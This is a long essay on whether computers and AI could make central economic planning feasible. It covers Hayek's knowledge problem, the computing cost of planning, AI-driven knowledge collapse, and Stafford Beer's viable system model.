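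Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that the biggest corporations, such as Walmart, are already laying the foundations for a planned socialist economy. Planning within companies is certainly common. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon imagined a Martian looking at the Earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The green areas would dominate the view in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations that run on instructions rather than prices.

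But every firm in Simon's picture also buys and sells in markets. Walmart does not have to work out what cotton is worth compared with diesel, because other people's buying and selling has set prices for both. It can stop stocking a product that loses money, and if it plans badly its customers can go elsewhere. The notebook page *Planned Economies* (2021), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, separates planning within an economy, which is inevitable, from planning a whole one. A firm also has a ready-made goal, so it can compare any two plans by their expected profit. Large firms therefore show that one headquarters can coordinate thousands of sites and a great many products, but not that it could do so without market prices.

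### The market as a slow computer

The argument that computers could make central planning work is much older than machine learning. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange described the market itself as a "computing device of the preelectronic age", which solves the economy's equations by trial and error, the method he had once wanted a planning board to use. The market works slowly, overshoots (as in business cycles), and may never reach a solution. Each wrong price also makes some people richer and others poorer, whereas a computer can test wrong answers without anybody losing a job.

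Lange acknowledged that some systems of equations might be too large for any computer, and that only the market could then handle them. Consumer goods would still be sold in shops, where actual purchases would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He thought computers had their clearest advantage in long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and investment changes those conditions. In his example, the television industry creates the demand for television sets, not the reverse.

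The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have made one of the fullest modern cases for central planning by computer. In *Against Hayek* (2007), they argue that a market can try out a different arrangement of the economy only by moving goods, workers and factories, which is why business cycles last three to seven years. They say that planners with the necessary data could work out in hours or days how every supplier should adjust to a change in consumer demand, and then order those adjustments directly.

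### How large is the calculation?

Cockshott and Cottrell illustrate the calculation with an economy that makes only bread, corn, coal and iron. Consumers want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Mining that coal and baking that bread use up 2,000 tons of iron, 1,500 tons of corn and 4,500 more tons of coal, and producing these takes more iron, corn and coal. Each round of the calculation adds less than the one before. After twenty rounds the totals settle at 3,708 tons of iron, 1,667 tons of corn and 34,896 tons of coal.

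The same method works for a real economy because most goods have few direct inputs. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* notes that yoghurt plays no part in making steel, so a computer can skip that entry and nearly all the others. Cockshott and Cottrell did the calculation for a million products in 68 seconds on a cheap 2004 personal computer. They estimated that ten million products, roughly the number made in the Soviet Union, would take one processor about an hour, even with 2,000 inputs for each product.

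Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates about a thousand years for a different kind of calculation, linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. Given a value for each good and several ways of making many of them, the planner has to find the most valuable combination that limited cotton, machine time and labour allow, rather than start with a list of what to produce. With the best methods Shalizi knew, the time needed to guarantee a solution grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

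In 2012, commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, a time Shalizi generously reduced to one second. Twelve million was also one estimate of the number of Soviet products. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate entry for each product in each place. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables, and the solving time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds.

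Cockshott replied that the critics were assuming "pathologically inefficient" methods, as P2P Foundation reports. Shalizi (2012) answered in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott had shown only how to add up the resources needed for a plan that somebody has already chosen. This slightly understates what Cockshott's algorithm does. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990), Cockshott used a program to shift limited stocks between industries until output came as close as possible to a target, and he estimated that it would need 10 to 100 billion steps for a million products. But he took the target as given and assumed that each product came from one industry using a fixed recipe, which removes most of the choices. Kantorovich had taken up the subject because real factories could make the same thing in several ways.

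Shalizi's thousand-year estimate in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* assumed a desktop computer, and a reader commenting on the essay pointed out that supercomputers were already vastly faster. *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023) rates the American supercomputer Frontier at 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion arithmetic operations a second). That is about 11 million times the speed of the desktop the reader assumed. Frontier would cut the thousand years to under an hour, or to about six days if the desktop takes three minutes instead of one second to solve the smaller problem from which Shalizi extrapolated. These figures assume that Frontier's roughly 48,000 processors can divide the work perfectly, which Shalizi doubts because linear programs with irregular connections are hard to split up. Faster machines have since been built, and better algorithms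 have also helped. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003.

On these numbers, the calculation that looked impossible in 2012 is now feasible, but a more detailed plan can easily make it infeasible again. Bread on Monday is not a substitute for bread on Friday, so the plan must distinguish goods by date as well as place. If each product has a million combinations of place and date instead of a thousand, Shalizi's formula makes the one-second problem 10^21 times as long, and Frontier would need about three million years to solve it. His formula gives an upper limit, so planning a real economy might take less time, but the computing time depends mostly on which differences the planner decides to count.

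Economists of the Austrian school, that of Mises and Hayek, have had a similar argument with Cottrell. Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers together would need 10.5 quintillion years to find the best way to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion consumers. Cottrell's *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (2021) described a better method that would take a machine less than a hundredth as fast about five minutes. Cwik and Engelhardt objected that he had ignored how one good affects the value of another, as a baseball bat does a ball. They calculated that a one-exaflop machine would need 108,529 years for 8.2 billion consumers and the 373 million products on Amazon.

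That figure comes from assuming that every product affects how much each person values every other product. If each product affected only a hundred others, the same arithmetic would give about eleven days. Cottrell also considers the exercise absurd because it supposes that planners know how much every consumer would value every quantity of every good, which he says no serious socialist has proposed.

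Planners can make the problem smaller by grouping products. The economist John Quiggin, in Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), points out that people who build computer models of national economies already arrange goods and industries in a hierarchy, so they need not solve for a million products at once. This is attenuation, and it risks losing detail that planners need. Kantorovich criticised tables that lumped products together as too crude for planning. Planners could instead split the economy into parts and have a separate computer plan each one while largely ignoring the rest. But Shalizi observes that each computer would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would look much like what Marxists call the anarchy of the market.

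Planners could also settle for less than the best possible plan. Shalizi notes that accepting a slightly worse one saves little computing time with these methods, but real markets don't find the best plan either. Many goods have fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries. Linear programming can't solve problems with such costs, and the usual proofs that markets are efficient fail too. Cockshott and Cottrell argue that if finding the economy's ideal balance is too hard for a planning computer, it is also too hard for millions of people trading with one another. A planner who only has to do as well as a market therefore has an easier task than the one Shalizi estimated, though none of these estimates shows how much easier.

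### What the computer has to be told

Faster computers directly help a planner solve the equations, but not obtain the numbers that go into them. Shalizi's list of what a planner would need before starting includes the available quantity of every resource, every way of turning resources into products at every site, and the value of each product relative to all the others.

The case for planning is stronger on resources and methods than it was in Hayek's day. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that nobody knows which parts go into an Airbus A340, because the list is too long for any person and exists only in a database. Airlines similarly put information about empty seats into central booking systems in the 1970s. Such records are easy to copy and combine. However, Cockshott and Cottrell concede in a footnote that a record of a factory's inputs and outputs shows that a good result is possible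 but not how to achieve it.

AI adds most to the older argument through its potential to learn skills from watching people work. Ordinary software could already solve large systems of equations, but it couldn't do this. If AI can do it as widely as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, planners could collect much of the missing know-how along with the numbers. But people could still be dishonest, and Shalizi says a planner's mathematics can allow for random errors in the data but has no good way to deal with managers who lie about what their factories can make.

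The relative values of goods are even harder to obtain, because nobody already has them. A firm can rank its plans by profit, but planners who set all the prices also set the profits, so they can't use profit to decide what to aim for. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies for every towel, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Voters could not compare plans with billions of entries. If they voted on summaries, officials would make the remaining choices, which also determine whose wants come first. A dictator, being one person, would also have no real opinion on most of the entries, a point for which Shalizi cites Ashby's law. Staff who made the decisions instead would have no better idea of what the dictator wants.

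Lange, like Cockshott and Cottrell, avoids much of this problem by keeping shops. People spend their money as they like, and the planners use sales to measure demand and work out how much coal and iron is needed to meet it. The computer coordinates production, but shoppers supply most of the information about what to produce. An authority with narrower aims needs less of this information. A government that wants only steel, grain and public order can state its goals briefly and leave everyone else to cope with whatever the plan ignores.

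## The case that a centre cannot have the knowledge it needs

Kantorovich's and Cockshott's methods turn a list of resources, recipes and goals into a plan. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that most of the economic problem is getting that list. He thought that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best way to use it would be a matter of logic. But the information exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held separately by millions of people. Economists call this the **knowledge problem**.

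Hayek did not object to planning as such. A baker who orders flour for the weekend is planning. The dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves, and Hayek thought the answer depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know.

### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Someone may know that a machine stands idle half the week, that a colleague has a skill nobody is using, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when deliveries stop. A shipper may earn a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. This knowledge soon goes out of date, and others can benefit from it only if the person who has it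 makes the decision or willingly helps to make it.

People need such knowledge because circumstances keep changing. If nothing unexpected happened, a ministry could write one plan and keep to it. Hayek says national totals stay steady only because people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Even a highly mechanised factory constantly needs roof tiles, stationery and other things it cannot make.

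Local managers could report all this to the ministry, but Hayek thought statistics would leave out the important part. To produce a total, officials must combine things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. A region's 400 tonnes of flour might include 60 tonnes that are damp and 90 that are on the wrong side of a closed bridge. He concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

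That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argues that the price system supplies this knowledge. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin. Either way, the price of tin rises. Canneries use less of it, some buyers switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin although nobody ordered them to and only a handful know, or need to know, why the price rose.

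In Ashby's terms, a price is a drastic attenuation. A cannery's manager sees one number instead of a report on every mine and every use of tin. Regional flour totals are attenuation too, but the official who reads them decides without the local detail, while the manager still has all the detail about her own cannery. Hayek claimed only that prices move people in the right direction, not that the result is perfect. A price also leaves out whatever neither buyer nor seller pays for, such as smoke from the smelter.

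### Prices for ovens and land

Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not do without market prices for factories, machines and land. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, note he granted that planners meant well and had already decided which final goods to produce. The planners would still have to choose how to make those goods.

Suppose the bread ministry wants a million loaves a night. It could bake them in ten large bakeries and drive them long distances, or in 2,000 small ones near the shops. The large bakeries need more diesel and special machinery, while the small ones need more bakers and buildings. The ministry cannot add up litres, machines and hours, so it needs a common unit to compare the two methods. Some socialists had proposed hours of labour, but Mises objected that this ignores the scarcity of natural resources.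 Two methods that took the same number of hours would count as equal, even if one used far more of a rare metal.

The Italian economist Enrico Barone wrote down the equations for a socialist ministry of production in 1908, and Lange later drew on them. In a chapter of a 2024 book from the British free-market think tank IEA, the economist Peter Boettke points to a passage that he says Lange overlooked. Barone thought a ministry could conceivably solve the equations on paper if it knew the technical coefficients, meaning how much flour, fuel and labour each method uses per loaf. But he found it "frankly inconceivable" that anyone could work out the cheapest coefficients in advance. People learn them by experiment, and some experiments fail. Boettke takes this as support for competition between firms. But Barone wrote that the ministry could not do without the experiments, which leaves open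 whether it could run them itself.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Most of Hayek's 1945 examples involve knowledge that somebody already has. Later writers in his tradition, especially Israel Kirzner and Don Lavoie, put more weight on what nobody knows until people compete. According to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), a firm does not know how it will cope with a new technology until it tries, and consumers do not know what they will choose until they face real goods at real prices.

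Kirzner's central figure is the entrepreneur, who acts on a guess that people will pay more for something than it costs to provide. Suppose a baker thinks that commuters would buy warm rolls at a bus station at six in the morning. If she is right, she makes a profit and others copy her; if not, she loses money and stops. Until somebody tries, no record contains the answer. Lavoie argued in a 1990 essay that even the most advanced computers would not solve this problem of discovery, according to P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*.

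Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, apply the argument to AI. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in 2016 that data might let people find the market's invisible hand and that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades. They reply that this mistakes a problem of discovery for a problem of computation, because the relevant knowledge emerges only when people exchange things they own. In his IEA chapter, Boettke says more bluntly that this knowledge does not exist outside the market.

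### Why AI might not help

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which already exists and which AI collects very well, from knowledge, which people produce by acting and judging in a particular situation. He builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people with limited time and information use rules of thumb instead of finding the best option. AI can find the best option when somebody can list the options and constraints, but in a truly uncertain situation nobody can. Davidson extends this to companies, whose internal planning depends on outside market prices, and he expects AI to increase planning without necessarily improving it. This seems too pessimistic for companies. A supermarket chain that uses AI to forecast demand more accurately will plan better, and it can still rely on outside prices.

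Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI, learn patterns from records of an economy that markets coordinate. The 2026 preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that a planner without markets would lack records of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by using something one way rather than another, because only competitive bidding reveals it. A ministry that trained a model on this year's prices and then abolished markets might plan next year fairly well, but those prices would become less relevant every year. The preprint also analyses which of 127 AI firms survive, but that analysis does not test whether planning works.

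In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli claims that planning is impossible in principle, however good the AI. He classifies agents by what they can do. A speed camera responds to a fast car in one fixed way. A chess program chooses its moves but not its goal. A person can adopt a new goal, such as leaving the office to stroll by a lake. Entrepreneurs constantly adopt new goals, whereas the managers, ministries and AI systems of a planned economy pursue only the goals the plan gives them.

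This proof depends partly on a footnote in which Martinelli assumes that AI with general human abilities is impossible. That assumption is risky, because AI agents already carry out long tasks and choose their own intermediate goals. He also expects planners to give each of a thousand people the exact car they would have chosen in a free market, which is a very demanding standard. But part of his argument does not depend on what AI can do. A planned economy has the same people as a market economy, and its factory managers can also think of new products. They are not allowed to act on their ideas, because a central plan cannot work if managers depart from it.

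### What remains if machines capture local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much of what people know from experience into data. If they are right, Hayek's point about statistics loses most of its force. He was describing officials who had to aggregate information before they could use it, but software can store the moisture and location of every sack of flour. A sensor can detect an idle machine and a booking system can list a half-empty steamer within seconds. The centre may even acquire tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot readily put into words, if models can learn it by watching them work.

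People's willingness to cooperate is harder to capture. In one of Martinelli's examples, a planner looking for the best car for a woman called Sarah would need to know that her local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount because she is the one asking. A state that read her messages could find out about the uncle, but he might not offer the discount to a ministry. People who fear the ministry may also lie to it.

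Sensors also cannot record the results of something nobody has tried. A model could predict how the rolls would sell at one bus station from sales at others, and good predictions would reduce the number of trials needed. Predictions would help least with products unlike anything already on sale.

### A ministry that runs its own trials

The argument about discovery shows that someone has to experiment, but not that only private firms can. Lange's planning board was to find prices by trial and error, and Dapprich and Greenwood describe a modern version for consumer goods. People receive tokens they can spend but not pass on. The ministry adjusts each product's token price as Lange proposed and makes more of anything that sells for more than it costs to produce. This lets the ministry find out what people want from the range it already offers.

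Planners can measure costs by calculating shadow prices. The shadow price of a resource is how much one more unit of it would increase the value of the best plan. Suppose a bakery has 100 sacks of flour and 80 hours of oven time. A batch of bread takes two sacks and one hour and is worth 50 tokens. A batch of cakes takes one sack and two hours and is worth 40. The best plan is 40 batches of bread and 20 of cakes, worth 2,800 tokens. An extra sack would add 20 tokens to this value and an extra hour would add 10, so these are their shadow prices.

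Suppose a baker invents a bun that takes one sack of flour and one hour of oven time per batch. At shadow prices of 20 and 10 tokens, these resources are worth 30 tokens in their present uses, so the buns are worth making if a batch will sell for 35. She needs to know nothing else about the plan, just as Hayek's tin users need to know nothing about the mine. This is a good reply to Mises, since it gives the bakery a cost for flour and oven time without anyone owning them. But the shadow prices depend on recipes and values that the ministry already had, and 35 is a guess until somebody has bought the buns.

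The planners could update these figures often. Dapprich and Greenwood cite Cockshott's projection that a supercomputer could plan 200 million products over five years in 22 minutes, which would allow a new plan every day. They acknowledge that Dapprich's own model plans for whole sectors, not individual sites. They also leave open why a baker would invent a bun if she gained nothing from it.

The ministry could test the buns too. If each trial used 20 of its 5,000 shops for two weeks, it could run 6,500 trials a year. It could compare each trial with similar shops elsewhere and share the results with every baker, which competing firms would be unlikely to do. Robert Murphy, an economist in Hayek's tradition, argues that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Dapprich and Greenwood cite a reply by Cottrell and colleagues that a market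 cannot consider infinitely many products either, because it has a finite number of entrepreneurs with a finite number of ideas.

A ministry is more likely to struggle with choosing what to try and when to stop. If it turns an idea down, nobody else can take it up, whereas an inventor refused by one bank can go to another. An official who approved a failing product may also keep it going to avoid embarrassment, while a private firm would run out of money. The ministry could partly solve these problems by giving many independent teams their own budgets, but it would then have to let them fund ideas it thinks are bad.

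### AI agents that bid against each other

Greenwood suggested in 2007 that planners could use a "virtual factor market" to allocate materials and machines. With today's AI, a ministry could give every bakery a software agent and let the agents bid for flour, ovens and vans.

How much the ministry could learn from the bids depends on where the agents get their valuations. If they calculate the value of flour from the ministry's own data, the auction is just another way to solve the ministry's equations. The prices may be useful, but the ministry could have worked them out itself. If an agent instead bids for a baker who has her own idea about buns, and who keeps the profit or bears the loss, its bids can give the ministry new knowledge. They would then supply the opportunity costs that *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* identifies as missing.

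Whether this would still be central control depends on whether the ministry can overrule the results. But a baker who expects it to cancel her purchase or take her profit has less reason to look for new ideas or to bid what the flour is worth to her. The more firmly the ministry commits to accepting the results, the more it learns but the less control it has over who gets the flour. It could still set taxes, reserve flour for hospitals and write the auction rules, but it would then be more like a government overseeing a market than a planner.

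Using many agents would not guarantee different ideas, either, because agents running on copies of one model might all make the same mistake about commuters and warm rolls.

### When good advice uses up the knowledge behind it

AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge in an economy without central planning. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a related concern in a June 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He wrote that Hayek cared about the creation of information as much as its use, so an AI that did all the market's calculations would not answer Hayek's argument. But he also doubted that markets would keep information dispersed, because Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI and a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model.

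Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI could make people learn less. Each person in the model has to judge a general matter, such as how a disease works, and a particular one, such as a patient's symptoms. Judging the particular case correctly is worth nothing without general knowledge. The same effort teaches people about both, but they personally benefit only from what they learn about their own case. Each person also adds a little to a shared stock of general knowledge that later generations use. AI advises people only about their own cases.

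Let X be the precision of the general knowledge in the pool, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. Each of I people makes an effort e, and each unit of effort adds λ to the pool. The world also changes at random, with variance Σ² per period, which makes old knowledge less accurate. The next period's precision, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

If Σ² is 0.1 and nobody learns anything, a precision of 5 falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2. Better AI advice reduces e, the effort people put into studying cases, because they gain less from studying a case if they already have a good answer. This shrinks the pool of general knowledge, which reduces effort further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a case.

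Whether general knowledge collapses depends on ε, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X to the power of ε/2. If X halves, maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort. People halve their effort if ε is 2, so knowledge recovers, but they cut it to an eighth if ε is 6, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If ε is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all, and every society does once AI advice is accurate enough. If ε is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not cause this collapse.

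Under either condition, making AI advice more accurate beyond a certain level leaves people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less precise to keep it below that level. Above the dividing line, when very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the level that causes total collapse. That fraction is always over 80%, and is 86% if ε is 6. A regulator aiming that close to the collapse level would need to know ε accurately in every field, which is itself a knowledge problem.

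Nobody has measured ε for the model. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call people's responsiveness to AI the pivotal unknown, and their review of the evidence is inconclusive. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but programmers may still be doing that reasoning in private chats. Studies of customer support and professional writing show that people work faster with AI. They may use the time saved to learn something else, a possibility the model leaves out. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that adding overlapping generations to the model would change its results on stability.

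The model's basic version also assumes that AI creates no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices and can prove theorems, because a computer can check the results. When they let AI add to general knowledge, the worst outcome is a low level of it instead of none. AI's contributions to research make a total collapse unlikely, but people could still end up knowing much less about matters that are hard to check.

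The model has no planner, and people in it learn too little even without AI, because nobody pays them for what they add to the pool of general knowledge. A government could pay them, or require years of training as it does for doctors. Pooling general knowledge across a whole society also always helps in the model, which favours some centralisation. But people there make an effort to learn only because they make their own decisions. If a ministry decided everything, they would have no reason to learn unless it paid them to, and the pool would shrink unless AI refilled it. A bread ministry that replaced its bakers' judgement with an AI trained on their past decisions would face the same problem when customers' tastes changed.

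## Stafford Beer's case for spreading control across levels

Beer agreed with Hayek that no centre can know enough to run a society in detail, but he did not want to leave all coordination to the market. He thought an organisation could act as a whole while its parts dealt with most of their own problems, so the centre would never have to match the variety of everything below it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which applies his ideas to AI agents, explains that a wholly independent unit would no longer belong to the larger organisation, while units with no independence would make the organisation unmanageable.

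Beer worked out how to strike this balance in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books, calling the result the **viable system model**. *Digitalization of the Logistics Process in Short Food Supply Chains* quotes his definition of a viable system as one that is "self-sustaining, or survival worthy". He based the model on the human nervous system, which keeps the heart and lungs working without conscious thought and involves the higher brain only when something needs a decision.

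### The five functions

Beer thought that any organisation able to survive must perform five functions, which he numbered Systems 1 to 5. They are jobs rather than departments, so one person may do all five in a small bakery, while different people usually do each one in a hospital. A consultant who uses the model looks for any job that nobody is doing.

System 1 consists of the operating units that do the work the organisation exists to do. In a hospital these are the wards and operating theatres, and each deals directly with its own patients.

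System 2 coordinates the units so that they don't get in one another's way. If every surgical ward operates on Mondays, they will all run short of beds on Wednesdays, even though each ward's timetable is sensible by itself. A shared timetable prevents this without anyone telling a surgeon how to operate. Standard drug names and a booking system for the scanner serve the same purpose.

System 3, day-to-day management, divides staff, money and beds among the wards and agrees with each what it will deliver in return. Because the wards write the reports that managers read, Beer added an audit function, System 3*, through which managers sometimes check the wards directly. For example, a pharmacist might arrive unannounced to count the drugs on a ward.

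System 4 deals with the outside world and the future, including next winter's flu, new treatments and an ageing population. It often conflicts with System 3. The System 3 manager wants every nurse on the wards this week, while the System 4 planner wants to send ten of them away for training.

System 5 settles such conflicts and decides what kind of organisation this is. It might have to choose whether the hospital should keep a maternity unit that loses money.

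### Organisations inside organisations

A ward also has to coordinate its shifts, manage its budget, check its own work, prepare for new treatments and decide what it is for. In Beer's model, it is therefore a viable system with its own five functions. The hospital is in turn one operating unit of a regional health service, and the region is a unit of the national one. Beer called this nesting recursion and used the same model at every level.

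An organisation chart shows only who answers to whom, and Beer thought such charts served largely to apportion blame. A recursive structure can look like an ordinary hierarchy, but each of its units needs enough decision-making power to stay viable, according to *Systemic Problem Structuring in a Complex Hospital Environment using Viable System Diagnosis*, which applies the model to an orthopaedic department.

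The levels also need a way to pass on urgent news. Beer proposed alarms that he called algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. A unit's managers get the first alarm when its results differ significantly from what it should achieve. If they do not fix the problem within a set time, the alarm goes to the level above, and then to the next.

Beer used three figures to decide when something was wrong. Suppose a surgical ward operates on 40 patients a week, could manage 60 with its present staff and equipment, and could reach 100 if the hospital repaired a second theatre. Its productivity is 40/60, or 0.67, its latency is 60/100, or 0.6, and its overall performance is the product of the two, 0.4. Managers at higher levels can watch these ratios without knowing anything about surgery. A sudden fall in productivity sets off an alarm, and so does a sudden rise, because other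 wards may want to copy whatever caused it.

### Following the variety through a health service

Suppose a national health service has 100 hospitals, each with 20 wards of 25 patients. If each patient needs one of sixteen possible treatments on a given day, each contributes 4 bits of variety, so a ward has 100 bits and the country has 200,000. Doctors and nurses handle nearly all of it at the bedside. They have the requisite variety to do this, which no minister has, because they can choose among sixteen responses for each patient.

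Each ward sends the hospital's managers one of four messages: it is coping, it is short of staff, it is short of beds, or something unusual is happening. That is 2 bits a ward, or 40 bits for the hospital. If each hospital then sends the ministry one message of the same kind, the ministry receives 200 bits, a thousandth of the variety at the bedside.

The ministry's decisions gain variety as they pass down to the wards. Suppose the ministry has sixteen standing orders and chooses the one that tells every ward to free two beds. That choice takes 4 bits. Each ward must then decide which two of its 25 patients can go home, a choice among 300 possible pairs, or about 8.2 bits. Across 2,000 wards, people who know the patients supply roughly 16,500 bits of selection.

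The four messages can also leave out signs of a disaster. If thirty hospitals each have one patient with a strange pneumonia, none of them may think its case is worth reporting, although thirty cases together would mean an outbreak. Some details, such as laboratory results, therefore have to reach the centre without local staff first deciding whether they matter. AI could help a great deal by searching every hospital's results for patterns that no hospital could see alone. The ministry could find an outbreak this way without choosing anybody's treatment.

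National averages would hide other differences too. *New Zealand Pae Ora Healthcare Reforms 2022*, which uses Beer's model to examine a national reorganisation, notes that health needs differ between Māori and non-Māori communities, between cities and the countryside, and between richer and poorer areas. On a smaller scale, *Applying Complexity Theory to a Hospital Complex Patient Care Program* (Borghmans, Fernandes and Newnham, 2021) reports that a programme redesigned on Beer's principles let a fairly small number of clinicians coordinate care for many patients with complicated conditions, each of whom dealt with several providers. The paper describes only one programme, so a different design might have worked just as well.

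### How much freedom a unit keeps

According to Corfield's *Stafford Beer* (2023), Beer held that a viable system should give its parts as much autonomy as possible "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". For example, a hospital ward may arrange its own shifts and choose its own treatments, but not use up the hospital's entire supply of an antibiotic.

If the centre alone judges when the whole is under threat, it can call any disagreement a threat and take back as much freedom as it likes without breaking the rule. It would still be a central authority, however rarely it interfered.

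Beer had two reasons for wanting autonomy. The first was that managers could not process enough information to direct everything, a reason that weakens as software processes more. The second was that he valued freedom and thought institutions should produce it. In his 1973 Canadian radio lectures, published as *Designing Freedom* (1974), he proposed to redesign government as a "liberty machine". *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) quotes him as wanting a system "that has liberty as its output". If freedom is the purpose, a ministry that could run every ward from the capital would still have a reason to leave the wards autonomous.

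Beer also argued in the lectures that institutions were misusing computers. A head office that automates its existing paperwork gets more figures than it can absorb, and can supervise people more closely without understanding their work any better. He wanted computers to filter information at each level so that people there could act on it. He also wanted to give individuals more variety through personalised teaching and computer searches of recorded knowledge, which the internet has since largely provided.

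However, Beer's picture of good government in the same lectures included "nerves extending from the governmental brain throughout the country", which continuously took in information. A network built for this purpose could also carry every detail to the top. Whether it did would depend on the filters and on who controlled them, and a later government could change the filters without changing the network.

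### Beer and Hayek

Beer and Hayek met only once, at a 1960 symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois. Beer presented a plan for a fully automatic factory whose "brain" might be a colony of living creatures, which would respond to market data as they would to a change in their surroundings. He later fed iron filings to water fleas so that he could influence them with a magnetic field, but the experiment failed because the fleas excreted the filings into their tank. According to Beer's diary, Hayek thought his approach to controlling companies was "a revelation compared with the classical modes of analysis".

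Hancock argues that Beer and Hayek shared a philosophy. Both admired Ashby, and both thought that nobody could fully know an economy. *The science of the unknowable* finds the same attitude in all Beer's projects, a belief that the world can always surprise us. Both men also thought that people could set the right conditions for an order to form by itself, and then use that order. Hayek illustrated this in 1964 with a magnet under a sheet of paper covered with iron filings. Anyone can predict the general shape the filings will form, but not where each one will lie.

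Hayek wanted the same general rules for everybody and let prices do the rest, so his market has no purpose as a whole. Beer's organisations have purposes, and their managers can move resources to a unit in trouble. The two therefore correct mistakes differently. In Hayek's market, a baker who has misjudged demand finds out by losing money. Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, shows that Hayek took the idea of negative feedback, in which a system uses its errors to correct itself, from cybernetics. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, explains that Hayek used this idea to argue that a market must constantly disappoint people's expectations, and that the idea of social justice therefore does not apply to the results.

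In Beer's model, the baker's losses would set off an alarm, and the level above could help. That is kinder, but a bakery that expects to be rescued has less reason to avoid trouble. The level above must also judge whether the bakery is unlucky or badly run, which takes some of the local knowledge that Hayek said it would lack.

Their politics differed even more, though both agreed that a centre cannot know everything. Hancock concludes that Beer favoured economic centralisation as a condition for political freedom, whereas Hayek favoured political centralisation to protect economic freedom. Beer had worked for Allende's elected socialist government. Hayek visited Chile in 1977, under the military ruler who had overthrown that government, and later told a Chilean newspaper that he would prefer a liberal dictator to a democracy without liberalism.

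### What AI loses when it summarises

Davies uses Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* to explain why large organisations make terrible decisions for which nobody seems responsible. Top executives can cause such decisions just by setting unrealistic profit targets and spending too little on legal and compliance staff. Davies also complains that "feedback" has come to mean messages that decision-makers will probably ignore. The economist J. Bradford DeLong (2024), in a review of the book, calls reviving Beer's discipline the best way to reform such organisations, because it aims to keep information flowing in balance between decision-makers and the people affected by their decisions.

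The political scientist Henry Farrell applies Davies's and Beer's ideas to social media in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Shalizi argue that AI belongs in the same family as markets and bureaucracies. Each condenses a society too complex for anyone to grasp into something people can use, and loses detail in doing so. They call such a summary a coarse-graining. Prices and census categories are examples, and a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous quantity of text. In an earlier article with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they also argue that these summaries affect what people know and decide.

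Some people gain from what a summary leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the mixture at a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how.

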